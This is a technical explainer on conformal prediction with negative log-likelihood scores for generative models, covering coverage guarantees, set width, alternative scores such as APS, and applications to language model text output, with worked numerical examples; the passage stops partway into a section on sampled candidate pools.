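# Conformal prediction with negative log-likelihood scores: what set width says about generative model outputs

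## What is a conformal prediction set, and what does it guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for quantifying the uncertainty of a predictive model's output. It returns a prediction set, a collection of candidate outputs that contains the true output with a probability the user picks in advance, often 90%. The set is a short list of labels for an image classifier, a range of temperatures for a weather model, and a collection of possible answers for a language model. The method works with any model, from a fitted straight line to a large neural network, because it uses only the model's numerical outputs and examples with known true outputs.

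The idea comes from *Learning by Transduction* (1998, posted online in 2013), in which Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik wanted a classifier to report how much evidence supported each label it gave. They used a support-vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary that depends on a small number of training examples. Their procedure gave a new case each possible label in turn, refitted the machine each time, and checked whether the case looked unusual compared with the other examples under that label. In their experiments on telling a handwritten 2 from a 7, with 800 training examples, confidence was typically between 90 and 95%.

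Refitting the model for every candidate label is practical with two labels and 800 examples, but impractical with a modern network. *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) introduced a version that avoids refitting by training the model once and keeping separate examples for calibration. Statisticians now call this split conformal prediction. It is the most widely used form of the method and the only realistic one for a large generative model.

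### The model and its score

A generative model here is a conditional distribution q(y|x). Given an input x, such as a question, a photograph, or the last ten positions of a car, it spreads probability over the possible outputs y. The model's distribution q may be far from the true one.

Conformal prediction also needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse a candidate output fits the input according to the model. With a generative model the usual starting point is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

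s(x, y) = −log q(y|x).

The logarithm is natural, so the score is measured in nats. An output with probability 1 scores 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 scores 0.69, one with probability 0.1 scores 2.30, and each further tenfold drop in probability adds 2.30. For continuous outputs, q is a probability density. Densities can exceed 1, which makes the NLL negative, but this doesn't affect the method because it uses only the order of the scores. The coverage guarantee holds for every score, so it is not a reason to prefer the NLL, though there are other good reasons.

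### The split procedure

1. Train the model and leave it alone from then on. Set aside n labelled cases (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) that played no part in training. They form the calibration set.
2. Score the true output of each case: Sᵢ = −log q(yᵢ|xᵢ).
3. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold τ.
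4. For a new input x, keep every candidate y with −log q(y|x) ≤ τ, which is the same as q(y|x) ≥ e^(−τ). The candidates that remain are the prediction set C(x).

The n+1 in step 3 is a small correction. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the formula picks the 901st smallest score instead of the 900th. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that the share of calibration scores under a given threshold is only a noisy estimate of the share of future scores under it, and that a threshold chosen to cover exactly 90% of the calibration set would cover slightly less than 90% of future cases on average. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible output. A 90% set therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases to exclude anything, and a 99% set needs at least 99.

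Take n = 19 and α = 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose that score is 2.30 nats. Since e^(−2.30) is about 0.10, any output with a probability of about 0.10 or more enters the set. Now a new input arrives for which the model has four possible outputs:

| Candidate | Probability | NLL (nats) | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.36 | yes |
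| B | 0.20 | 1.61 | yes |
| C | 0.06 | 2.81 | no |
| D | 0.04 | 3.22 | no |

The prediction set is {A, B}, and its width, the number of outputs in it, is 2. The cut-off of 0.10 comes from how the model scored true outputs in the calibration set, and it equals α in this example only by coincidence. If the 18th score had been 3.00 nats, the cut-off would have been about 0.05 and the set would also have included C, with α still at 0.1.

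### Why the set covers the true output

The proof only requires counting ranks. Assume first that no two scores can be equal. The new case's true output is not yet known, but it has a score, S₍ₙ₊₁₎. All n+1 scores come from applying one fixed function to n+1 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, then so are the scores. The new score is therefore equally likely to be at any position from 1 to n+1 in the sorted list of all n+1 scores.

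The true output enters the prediction set exactly when S₍ₙ₊₁₎ is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens when at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, or in other words when its rank among all n+1 scores is k or less. The probability of that is k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, k/(n+1) is at least 1−α, and because rounding up adds less than 1 to k, it exceeds 1−α by less than 1/(n+1). Hence

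1−α ≤ P(true output in C(x)) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

In the example the probability is 18/20, exactly 0.90. With 1,000 calibration cases it is 901/1001, or 0.9001.

The lower bound still holds if scores can tie, since a tie at the threshold only lets more outputs in. The upper bound can fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit that bound to Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. If every output has the same score, for example, every candidate sits exactly at the threshold and enters the set, so coverage is 100% whatever α is. To correct the upper bound, one has to add the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. This probability is usually zero for continuous outputs but not for discrete ones, because a calibration set may hold the same question with the same answer twice. Breaking ties at random restores the bound, though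 practitioners usually skip it, according to Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

The same argument can be read as a significance test of the hypothesis that a candidate y is the true output. The p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as y's, all divided by n+1. The prediction set contains every candidate whose p-value exceeds α. Only the 19th calibration score can be as high as candidate C's 2.81 nats, so C's p-value is at most 2/20 = 0.10 and C is excluded. Candidate B's score of 1.61 is below both the 18th and 19th calibration scores, so its p-value is at least 3/20 = 0.15 and B is included.

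### The one assumption about the data

The proof assumes only exchangeability. The guarantee therefore holds for any true distribution and any n, even when the model q is badly wrong, which is why people call the method distribution-free.

Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though these depend on one another. Randomly splitting one collection of labelled cases into calibration and test cases therefore guarantees exchangeability. There is no such guarantee for next year's inputs, because their distribution may differ from that of the calibration data. If there is such a distribution shift, the proof no longer applies, and the 90% coverage figure is only an extrapolation.

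Calibrating on cases the model was trained on is a less obvious way to lose exchangeability. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so their scores are too low. This makes the threshold too low, and the sets miss the true output at a rate above α. Step 1 therefore uses held-out cases. Strictly, the calibration cases and the new case only need to be exchangeable with each other once the training data are fixed.

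### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that the probability of coverage is an average over both possible inputs and possible calibration sets. Coverage for a particular kind of input, or with a particular calibration set, can differ substantially from this average.

The theorem allows error rates to differ across inputs. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a 5% error rate that consists of 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with this. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the error rate for each individual input unless its sets become uselessly large, as Vovk shows and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) restates.

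The average over calibration sets is easier to handle because the spread of coverage around it has an exact formula. A user has one calibration set and one threshold, and the prediction sets built with that threshold will cover a fixed share of future cases, perhaps 0.88 or 0.93. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes this realised coverage as a single draw from a known distribution, where the usual guarantee fixes only the mean.

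Let F(s) be the probability that the true output of a fresh case scores s or less, so that the realised coverage with threshold τ is F(τ). If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, then F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) behave like n independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. F(τ) is the k-th smallest of them, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. Its mean is k/(n+1), as in the rank argument. Its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2) when (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, and very close to that otherwise.

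For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the realised coverage is about 0.0095. Roughly 95 calibration sets in 100 give a realised coverage between 0.88 and 0.92, which is close enough for most uses. With the 19 cases of the worked example, the standard deviation is 0.065, and about one calibration set in twelve gives a realised coverage below 0.80. The theorem holds for both sizes, but it is much less reassuring for someone who must use a single threshold computed from 19 cases. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many labelled cases.

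A user who wants at least 90% coverage from the particular threshold they computed, and not just on average over calibration sets, can set the target slightly above 90%. Vovk's simplest bound is that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the realised error rate exceeds α by no more than √(−ln δ / 2n). For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this margin is 0.039, so running the procedure at α = 0.061 keeps the error rate at or below 10% with at least 95% probability. Using the Beta distribution directly, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do, gives a less conservative α of about 0.085, so the sets grow less.

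Exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage, but describing how coverage varies around that average requires independent cases. Exchangeable cases can share an influence that a larger calibration set does not average away.

### Coverage without any promise about width

Everything so far concerns how often the set contains the true output. None of it limits how many other outputs the set contains.

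A prediction set can meet a 90% coverage requirement and still be useless. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* that a predictor that always returns every possible output trivially meets the requirement. Angelopoulos and Bates consider a score that is pure random noise. The procedure still gives 90% coverage, but each candidate, true or false, enters the set with a probability of about 0.9. In the four-candidate example, such a set would hold 3.6 outputs on average, compared with 2 in the set based on the model's probabilities for that input. With 50,000 possible outputs, it would hold 45,000 on average.

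The upper bound on coverage prevents the set from covering the truth much more often than intended, but as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, it does not limit the set's size without further assumptions about the model. If the model fits poorly, a set may have to be very wide, even infinite, to reach 90% coverage, and a set of exactly that width satisfies both bounds.

Angelopoulos and Bates write that the size of a set gives an indication of the model's certainty, and most users read it that way. They may well be right if the score is sensible, but the claim needs separate evidence about the score and the model, because the rank argument for coverage holds even if set size is unrelated to the model's certainty.

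## Why use negative log-likelihood as the score?

The coverage guarantee holds for any score, so the reason to choose the NLL must be the size of its sets. The NLL set contains every output whose probability under the model's distribution q is at least a fixed cut-off t = e^(−τ), which makes it a level set of q. If q equals the true conditional distribution p, these sets have the smallest expected size of all rules with the same marginal coverage.

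### The smallest sets on average

*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) proves this for classification, where a set's size is the number of labels it contains. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about hypothesis tests, and amounts to swapping outputs between two rules.

Let C* be the rule that keeps y whenever p(y|x) ≥ t, with t chosen so that C* has coverage of exactly 1−α. Let C be any other rule with coverage of at least 1−α.

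1. The rival leaves out some outputs that C* keeps, a of them per input on average. It also adds some that C* rejects, b of them per input on average.
2. Every output it leaves out has a true probability of at least t, so leaving them out costs at least t·a in coverage.
3. Every output it adds has a true probability below t, so adding them gains at most t·b.
4. The rival covers at least as much as C*, so the gain is no smaller than the loss. Hence t·b ≥ t·a, and b ≥ a.
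5. The rival's expected size is that of C* minus a plus b, which is no smaller than that of C*.

The argument holds only if the cut-off gives coverage of exactly 1−α. When many outputs have the same probability, including all of them can raise coverage above the target. The rule then has to choose at random which outputs at the cut-off to keep.

Suppose half of all inputs are easy and half are hard, with these true probabilities:

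| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Hard | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A cut-off of 0.30 keeps A on easy inputs, and A and B on hard ones. Coverage is 0.98 on easy inputs and 0.82 on hard ones, for an average of 0.90, and the average set size is 1.5. Dropping B from the hard sets would lose 0.37 of coverage on those inputs. Adding every output still outside the sets would recover only 0.20, from C and D on hard inputs and B, C and D on easy ones.

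The same steps work for continuous outputs, with length or volume in place of the count. *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions* (Lei, Robins and Wasserman, 2011) states that, for data without inputs, the region bounded by a density contour has the least volume among all regions that hold a given share of the probability.

The cut-off can also be interpreted as a trade-off between set size and the risk of missing the true output. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, Zhang and Bates (2026) assign a penalty of 1 for each output in the set and 1/λ for missing the true one. Adding candidate y increases the size penalty by 1 and reduces the expected penalty for a miss by p(y|x)/λ, so the best set includes y exactly when p(y|x) ≥ λ. The level set with a cut-off of 0.10 is therefore the best choice for someone who considers a miss as bad as ten extra outputs.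 A user of conformal prediction chooses α instead, and the calibration scores then determine the penalty for a miss.

### What remains when the model is wrong

No real model's distribution q exactly equals the true distribution p. Coverage still holds, because the rank argument doesn't use p, but the prediction sets are no longer guaranteed to be the smallest possible, because they are level sets of q rather than p.

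In the example, suppose the model swaps B and C on hard inputs, giving B a probability of 0.10 and C 0.37. With the old threshold, the set for a hard input would be {A, C}, which covers only 55% of hard cases, and overall coverage would be about 77%. Fewer than 90% of the true outputs in the calibration set now score below that threshold, so it rises until B is included too. Sets for hard inputs then hold three outputs, and the average set size increases from 1.5 to 2.

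A model can also rank the outputs correctly for every input and still produce sets that are larger on average than necessary, because the same threshold applies to every input and so the ranking of probabilities across inputs matters too. Suppose the model is so overconfident on hard inputs that it gives B only 0.008 there. Any threshold low enough to include B on hard inputs also includes it on easy inputs, where the model gives it 0.01, so the average size is 2 again.

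At a fixed cut-off, an error in an output's modelled probability increases the loss in Zhang and Bates's scheme only if the true and modelled probabilities fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.10, for example, a model that gives an output a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6 returns the same set as a perfect model, as long as none of its other errors cross the cut-off.

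Sadinle and colleagues bound how far the estimated sets can be from the ideal ones. They measure the gap by the probability that a random case (X, Y) falls inside one set and outside the other. With high probability this is at most a constant times

ε^γ + K·√(log n / n),

where ε is the largest error in the model's probabilities, K is the number of possible outputs, and γ describes how quickly cases accumulate near the cut-off. The first term comes from the model and the second from estimating with n cases. The second term vanishes only if K grows more slowly than √(n / log n). Ignoring the constant, with K = 50,000, a typical vocabulary for a language model, it doesn't drop below 1 until n reaches about 60 billion. This is only an upper bound, and real sets may be much closer to ideal than it suggests, but it means that the theorem gives little direct reassurance about language models.

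The loss can be modest in small problems. In their 2011 paper, Lei and colleagues drew points from a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions in the plane, for which the ideal 90% region has an area of 28.0. They estimated the density by placing a bump on each data point and summing them. The conformal region's area averaged 34.3 with 200 points, about 22% above the ideal, and 31.1 with 1,000 points, about 11% above. Coverage was close to 90% in both cases. Every bump width they tried gave valid regions, but bumps that were too narrow or too broad gave larger ones.

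### Other scores that give the same sets

The NLL is not the only score with these properties. The procedure uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing function of the NLL returns the same sets. If g is such a function, the k-th smallest value of g(Sᵢ) is g(τ), and g(s) ≤ g(τ) exactly when s ≤ τ. With the threshold from the first worked example:

| Score | Threshold | Output enters when |
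|---|---|---|
| −log q(y given x) | 2.30 | q ≥ 0.10 |
| 1 − q(y given x) | 0.90 | q ≥ 0.10 |
| −q(y given x) | −0.10 | q ≥ 0.10 |
| 1 / q(y given x) | 10 | q ≥ 0.10 |

Classification papers mostly use the versions without a logarithm. Zhang and Bates use −q and call it the probability score. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) uses 1−q under the name LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier", after the paper by Sadinle and colleagues. Results about the size and coverage of LAC sets therefore apply unchanged to NLL sets.

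The function g has to be the same for every input. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) discusses a similar score, the reciprocal of an estimated joint density of x and y. The joint density is the density of the input times the conditional density of the output, so this score ranks the outputs for any one input in the same order as the NLL. But it also rises when the input is rare, so rare inputs get smaller sets than they would with the NLL. Dividing the NLL of a text by its number of tokens, a common adjustment for language models, also changes the sets, because the number of tokens varies between candidate texts.

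### What the logarithm adds

If −log q and 1−q give the same sets, the logarithm needs some other justification, and for generative models it has several.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each token a probability that depends on the input and the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 has a total probability of 0.09 and an NLL of 0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.41 nats. A threshold of 2.30 narrowly excludes this answer from the set, and the sum shows that most of its score comes from the last token.

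Multiplying many small probabilities can also produce a number too small for a computer to store. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 10^(−50), which a standard 32-bit number rounds to zero. Their NLL is 115 nats, which is easy to store. The score 1−q fails with far fewer tokens, since even in 64-bit arithmetic 17 of them make it round to exactly 1, the same score as an impossible answer. If the threshold itself rounds to 1, every possible output enters the set. The scores' exact mathematical equivalence therefore holds on a computer only when the probabilities are not too small.

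The NLL is also the loss that developers usually minimise when they train a generative model, where it is called log loss or cross-entropy. In *Calibrating AI Models for Few-Shot Demodulation via Conformal Prediction*, Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022) train a small neural network in a radio receiver to identify which symbol a transmitter sent. They train it with cross-entropy on a few known symbols, then use the same loss as the nonconformity score. For comparison, they also build the smallest set of symbols to which the model assigns 90% probability. With few training symbols, these sets missed the 90% coverage target, while the conformal sets reached it.

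The NLL score is also the training loss. The true distribution p minimises its expected value, so training pushes q towards the one distribution for which the NLL sets have minimal size. But training lowers the average score, while the threshold depends on the upper tail, so two models with the same average loss can have different thresholds. Suppose one model gives every true output a score of 1 nat, and another gives 80% of them 0.5 nats and 20% of them 3 nats. Both have an average loss of 1 nat. At 90% coverage, the first model's threshold is 1 nat, a probability cut-off of 0.37, and the second's is 3 nats, a cut-off of 0.05.

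Finally, a difference in nats means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Raising the threshold by 0.69 nats during recalibration halves the probability an output needs to enter the prediction set, whether that probability was 0.1 or one in a million. On the 1−q scale, the same proportional change in q can produce very different changes in the score. Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the score by 0.09, while reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the score by only 0.009.

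### A ceiling on the width of every set

The threshold in nats also sets a limit on how wide any set can be. An output enters only if q(y|x) ≥ e^(−τ). If m outputs enter, their probabilities add up to at least m·e^(−τ). Since the model's probabilities for one input sum to 1, m·e^(−τ) ≤ 1, and so

m ≤ e^τ.

At τ = 2.30, no set can hold more than ten outputs, whatever the input. For continuous outputs, the density is at least e^(−τ) everywhere in the set, so a set of volume V has probability at least V·e^(−τ). Since probability cannot exceed 1, V ≤ e^τ. The volume is in the units of y, so its numerical value changes if the user switches from metres to centimetres.

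The ceiling assumes only that q is a probability distribution, so it holds even for a badly wrong model and under distribution shift. A set reaches the ceiling when the model divides all its probability equally among e^τ outputs. Most sets are far narrower. In the first worked example, the ceiling was ten and the set held two outputs. If the model assigns total probability M to the outputs in a set, the ceiling tightens to M·e^τ.

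This does not conflict with the earlier point that coverage puts no limit on width, since nothing in the coverage theorem limits τ. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 outputs has a threshold of 10.8 nats and a ceiling of 50,000, so the ceiling excludes nothing. Its practical value depends on how low the threshold is:

| Threshold (nats) | Most outputs a set can hold |
|---|---|
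| 1 | 2 |
| 2.31 | 10 |
| 5 | 148 |
| 10 | 22,026 |
| 115.2 | about 10^50 |

The ceiling can be informative for choosing among a few labels or predicting the next token. For whole answers of fifty tokens, thresholds near the bottom of the table are plausible, and the ceiling then gives almost no information.

A fixed threshold therefore limits how large sets can get when a model becomes less certain. If the model spreads probability over more than e^τ outputs, fewer of them reach the cut-off, and the set can shrink or become empty.

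### Small sets or even coverage

Critics of the probability score object to how the sets in the level-set theorem achieve the smallest average size across inputs. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, point out that these sets use the same threshold for inputs with one obvious answer and inputs with many plausible ones. This often leads to poor conditional coverage, even when the model has learned the true probabilities. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the sets of minimal average size covered 98% of the easy cases and 82% of the hard ones, and they were small partly because they covered hard inputs less often.

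*CD-split and HPD-split* (Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern, 2020) gives an extreme example of this. For 97.5% of inputs, y follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and for the other 2.5% the standard deviation is 10,000. Using the interval from −2.25 to 2.25 for every input covers about 95% of all cases with a length of 4.5, but on the rare inputs it covers the truth only about twice in 10,000 cases. Intervals that cover about 95% of both kinds have an average length of roughly 1,000. The level set is empty for the rare inputs, so it never covers the truth there. This counts as a success under the theorem, though few users would consider it one.

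Rare outputs can also have low coverage even when total coverage is high. Sadinle and colleagues describe two classes whose measurements follow normal distributions with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, where 95% of cases belong to the first class. With a cut-off of one half, every set holds a single label and total coverage is 96%, but the sets cover 99% of the common class and only 32% of the rare one. They propose a separate threshold for each class, which suits a short list of labels but not free text, where most possible answers never appear in the calibration set.

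Romano and colleagues propose a different score for adaptive prediction sets (APS). It adds up the probabilities of all outputs ranked above y, then adds a random fraction of y's probability. For the hard input in the example, A scores somewhere between 0 and 0.45, B between 0.45 and 0.82, C between 0.82 and 0.92, and D between 0.92 and 1. Some versions leave out the random fraction and count y's probability in full or not at all.

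If q is correct, the true output's APS score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every input, easy or hard. A single threshold near 0.90 therefore covers about 90% of true outputs on both easy and hard inputs. The distribution of the NLL, by contrast, changes with the input, because true outputs score higher when the model spreads its probability more widely.

For the two kinds of input, the rules compare as follows when the model is correct:

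| | NLL (cut-off 0.30) | APS with random fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, easy inputs | 98% | 90% |
| Coverage, hard inputs | 82% | 90% |
| Average size, easy inputs | 1 | 0.92 |
| Average size, hard inputs | 2 | 2.8 |
| Average size overall | 1.5 | 1.86 |

Keeping coverage even makes the average set about 24% larger here. The theorem guarantees that, when q is correct, APS sets are on average at least as large as level sets with the same marginal coverage.

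For continuous outputs, the highest-density score of Izbicki and colleagues also works this way. It is the total probability the model gives to outputs with a higher density than y. (They use the probability of outputs with the same density or less, so a high value means a good fit.) For discrete outputs, they describe their method as equivalent to APS. If the model predicts a normal distribution, the score depends only on how many standard deviations y is from the mean, and a threshold of 0.90 always gives an interval of 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

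Suppose half the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 3. The highest-density intervals have lengths of 3.3 and 9.9, an average of 6.6, and cover 90% of outputs for each kind of input. The NLL intervals with 90% overall coverage have lengths of 4.1 and 8.4, an average of 6.3, and cover 96% and 84% of outputs, respectively. Equal coverage makes the intervals only about 5% longer on average, a far smaller increase than in the extreme case with a standard deviation of 10,000.

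How much APS increases set size varies between experiments. Romano and colleagues tested both scores on simulated data with ten classes and measured coverage in the worst-covered slice of inputs that contained at least a tenth of the cases. With the true probabilities, APS kept about 90% coverage in that slice with only slightly larger sets, while the probability score fell well short. On images of handwritten digits, with a neural network as the model, set sizes were comparable and APS again had better conditional coverage. With a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, both scores covered too little in the worst slice, and APS sets were larger.

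The gap in set size is greater with many classes. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) compares APS and the probability score with RAPS, a version of APS that penalizes outputs far down the ranking. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, the probability score gave the smallest sets. RAPS came close, and both were much smaller than APS. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes APS sets as much larger than those from the probability score, but lists the probability score's occasional empty sets as a drawback. Part of the reason for the gap is that APS adds labels until their total probability reaches a threshold. If ten labels hold 85% of the probability and the other 990 share the rest equally, APS needs about 330 more labels to reach 90%, while a cut-off on each label's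 probability can include just the first ten.

A score designed for even coverage does not always produce it. In a seven-class simulation by Izbicki and colleagues, their highest-density score gave larger sets and less even coverage than the probability score. Their more successful method, CD-split, keeps the model's density as the score but groups inputs with similar estimated cut-offs and calibrates a threshold for each group. This gave more even coverage than a single threshold, with slightly larger sets. CD-split is useful for anyone who wants to keep the NLL and has enough calibration cases for every group.

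NLL is also easier to compute than APS for a generative model. It needs only the model's probability for the candidate answer, whereas APS needs the total probability of all more likely answers, and a text of fifty tokens has too many of these to list. One can estimate the total by sampling answers from the model and finding the fraction that are more probable than the candidate, but this takes many samples for every calibration case and every new input. The estimate is also coarse in the range that matters for high coverage, because with 20 samples the score can only change in steps of 0.05.

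## How does the method work when the output is text?

A language model's NLL for a whole answer is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens. For an answer y with tokens y₁, …, y_L,

−log q(y|x) = −log q(y₁|x) − log q(y₂|x, y₁) − … − log q(y_L|x, y₁, …, y_(L−1)).

The sum has to include the last token, a special marker that ends the text. Without it, the formula would give the probability that an answer starts with these tokens, and "Paris" would always score at least as well as "Paris, France".

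Calibration requires no generated text. For each calibration question, the user gives the model the question followed by the known correct answer, called the reference answer, and adds up the NLLs of the answer's tokens. The user then sets the threshold τ from the sorted scores as usual. The set of all strings with an NLL of at most τ contains the reference answer for a new question with probability at least 1−α, but nobody can list all the strings in this set.

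### Easy to check, impossible to list

Suppose the reference answers are about 50 tokens long and the model gives each token an NLL of about 1 nat. The threshold is then near 50 nats, so the set can contain at most about e^50, or 5 × 10^21, strings. Listing that many at a billion per second would take about 160,000 years. The actual set may be far smaller and still be too large to use. If an answer has 20 places where the model gives two words equal probability, it has over a million equally probable versions.

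Checking a single string takes little compute. The user scores it the same way as a calibration answer and compares the total with τ. If τ is 50 nats, an answer that scores 43 is in the set and one that scores 58 is not, whether a person, this model or another model wrote it.

When the threshold τ is low, a search can also list the whole set. Adding a token never reduces the NLL, so once the NLL of a partial answer exceeds τ, the search can discard every continuation. The e^τ ceiling also applies to partial answers of any given length, so at most 10 survive at each length when τ is 2.30 nats, and at most 148 when τ is 5. Listing the set is practical for one-word answers but not for paragraphs.

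### Length bias

Each token adds to the NLL, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones regardless of quality. Suppose a wrong answer of two tokens has a total NLL of 2.4 nats, and a correct answer of twelve tokens has 0.3 nats per token, or 3.6 in total. With a threshold of 3 nats, the prediction set includes the wrong answer and excludes the correct one.

The usual remedy is to divide the NLL by the number of tokens. The wrong answer then scores 1.2 nats per token and the correct one 0.3, so their order reverses. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) uses a length-normalised likelihood to judge the quality of sampled answers.

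Coverage still holds with a per-token score, because it holds for any score. But the sets are no longer level sets of the model's distribution, so the result about smallest average size and the e^τ ceiling no longer apply. With a threshold of c nats per token, a string of L tokens needs a probability of at least e^(−cL), so up to e^(cL) strings of that length can enter the set. At 0.3 nats per token, this allows 20 strings of 10 tokens, 3.3 million strings of 50 tokens and about 10^13 strings of 100 tokens. There is no limit on the total over all lengths.

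Normalising by length can also overcorrect, because repetitive text often has very predictable tokens, and each one lowers the average. When all plausible answers have about the same length, the total and average negative log-likelihood rank them similarly, so the choice between the two scores matters little.

### Why the most probable text can be bad text

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that finds the most probable translation under a translation model. For more than half of the sentences in an English–German test set, that translation was the empty string.

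Summing token NLLs can give the empty string a lower score than a good translation. A good translation of 30 tokens at 0.5 nats each has a total NLL of 15 nats. The empty string's NLL is just that of the end marker, which is 9.2 nats if the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to stopping at once. Any threshold high enough to admit the good translation then also admits the empty string.

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the problem comes from searching for the most probable string, not necessarily from the model. They found that samples from translation models reproduce many statistics of human translations, but that the most likely translations account for so little probability that the top one is almost arbitrary.

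For example, suppose a text has 50 tokens and the model always gives one token probability 0.6 and another 0.4. The most probable string takes the first option every time and scores 25.5 nats. A typical sample takes the second option about 20 times and scores about 33.7 nats. The top string is about 3,300 times as probable as a typical one, yet it would appear only about once in 10^11 samples. Text written by people also tends to contain some less likely choices, so a level set that contains it must also include a huge number of more probable strings.

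### Paraphrases divide the probability

The NLL is computed for a specific string, but users usually care about meaning. Suppose a model assigns 60% of its probability to the answer Paris, divided equally among six wordings, and 25% to Lyon in a single wording. Each Paris string has a probability of 0.10 and scores 2.30 nats, while the Lyon string scores 1.39. Lyon therefore enters the prediction set first, although Paris has more than twice its total probability. Adding up the probabilities of strings with the same meaning gives Paris a score of 0.51 nats, so it enters before Lyon.

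Paraphrases also make it unreasonable to require the set to contain the exact reference string. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, point out that sets with this guarantee would be excessively large, because they would need to allow for every way of structuring a sentence. Many methods for text therefore guarantee that the set contains at least one acceptable answer. Depending on the task, this may be an answer that matches the reference after removing articles and punctuation, a program that passes all its tests, or a summary that shares enough wording with a human one. Coverage then depends on this check as well as on the model, and a more lenient check produces higher coverage.

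### Searching with a calibrated beam

One way to get a finite list is to search for probable strings. At each step, beam search extends each partial answer by one token and keeps a fixed number of the best results. In *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2024) calibrated this search on two tasks in which each input has one correct output string: adding integers of up to seven digits, and predicting the product of a chemical reaction in a standard text notation.

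The simpler method runs an ordinary beam search and then applies a conformal threshold to the finished strings. It calibrates only on cases where the beam contains the correct string, so overall coverage is roughly 1−α times the share of such cases. With five strings in the beam, that share was 96% for addition and 64% for reactions. With a 95% target within the beam, overall coverage was therefore 91% for addition and 61% for reactions. Doubling the beam to ten strings raised the share for reactions only to 70%.

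The score in these experiments is the sequence's probability divided by its length. Taken literally, this penalises long strings even more than the plain NLL does, unlike the usual normalisation, which divides the log-probability by length.

Their other method lets the beam grow and shrink by setting a separate threshold for each token position. The threshold for position 1 removes the worst-scoring share α of the calibration answers, judged by their first token. The threshold for position 2 removes the same share of the remaining answers, judged by their first two tokens, and so on. For a new input, the search keeps every partial answer that passes the threshold at each position, however many there are. After L positions, the guaranteed coverage is (1−α)^L.

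| Task | Level per token | Guaranteed coverage | Observed coverage | Average set width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, up to 5 tokens | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| | 98% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 4.8 |
| | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Reactions, up to 50 tokens | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |
| | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |

This removes the limit that a fixed beam puts on coverage, but it makes the sets much larger for long outputs. On the reaction task, raising coverage from 69% to 81% increased the average set size from 4 strings to 47, and many sets held more than 100. A 90% guarantee over 50 tokens would need a level of about 99.8% per token, which would make the sets even larger.

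### Candidate pools and the coverage ceiling

For open-ended text, most methods sample answers from the model instead of searching for probable ones. The prediction set is a subset of these samples. This avoids the problem that the most probable strings can be empty or arbitrary, but the set can contain an acceptable answer only if one was sampled.

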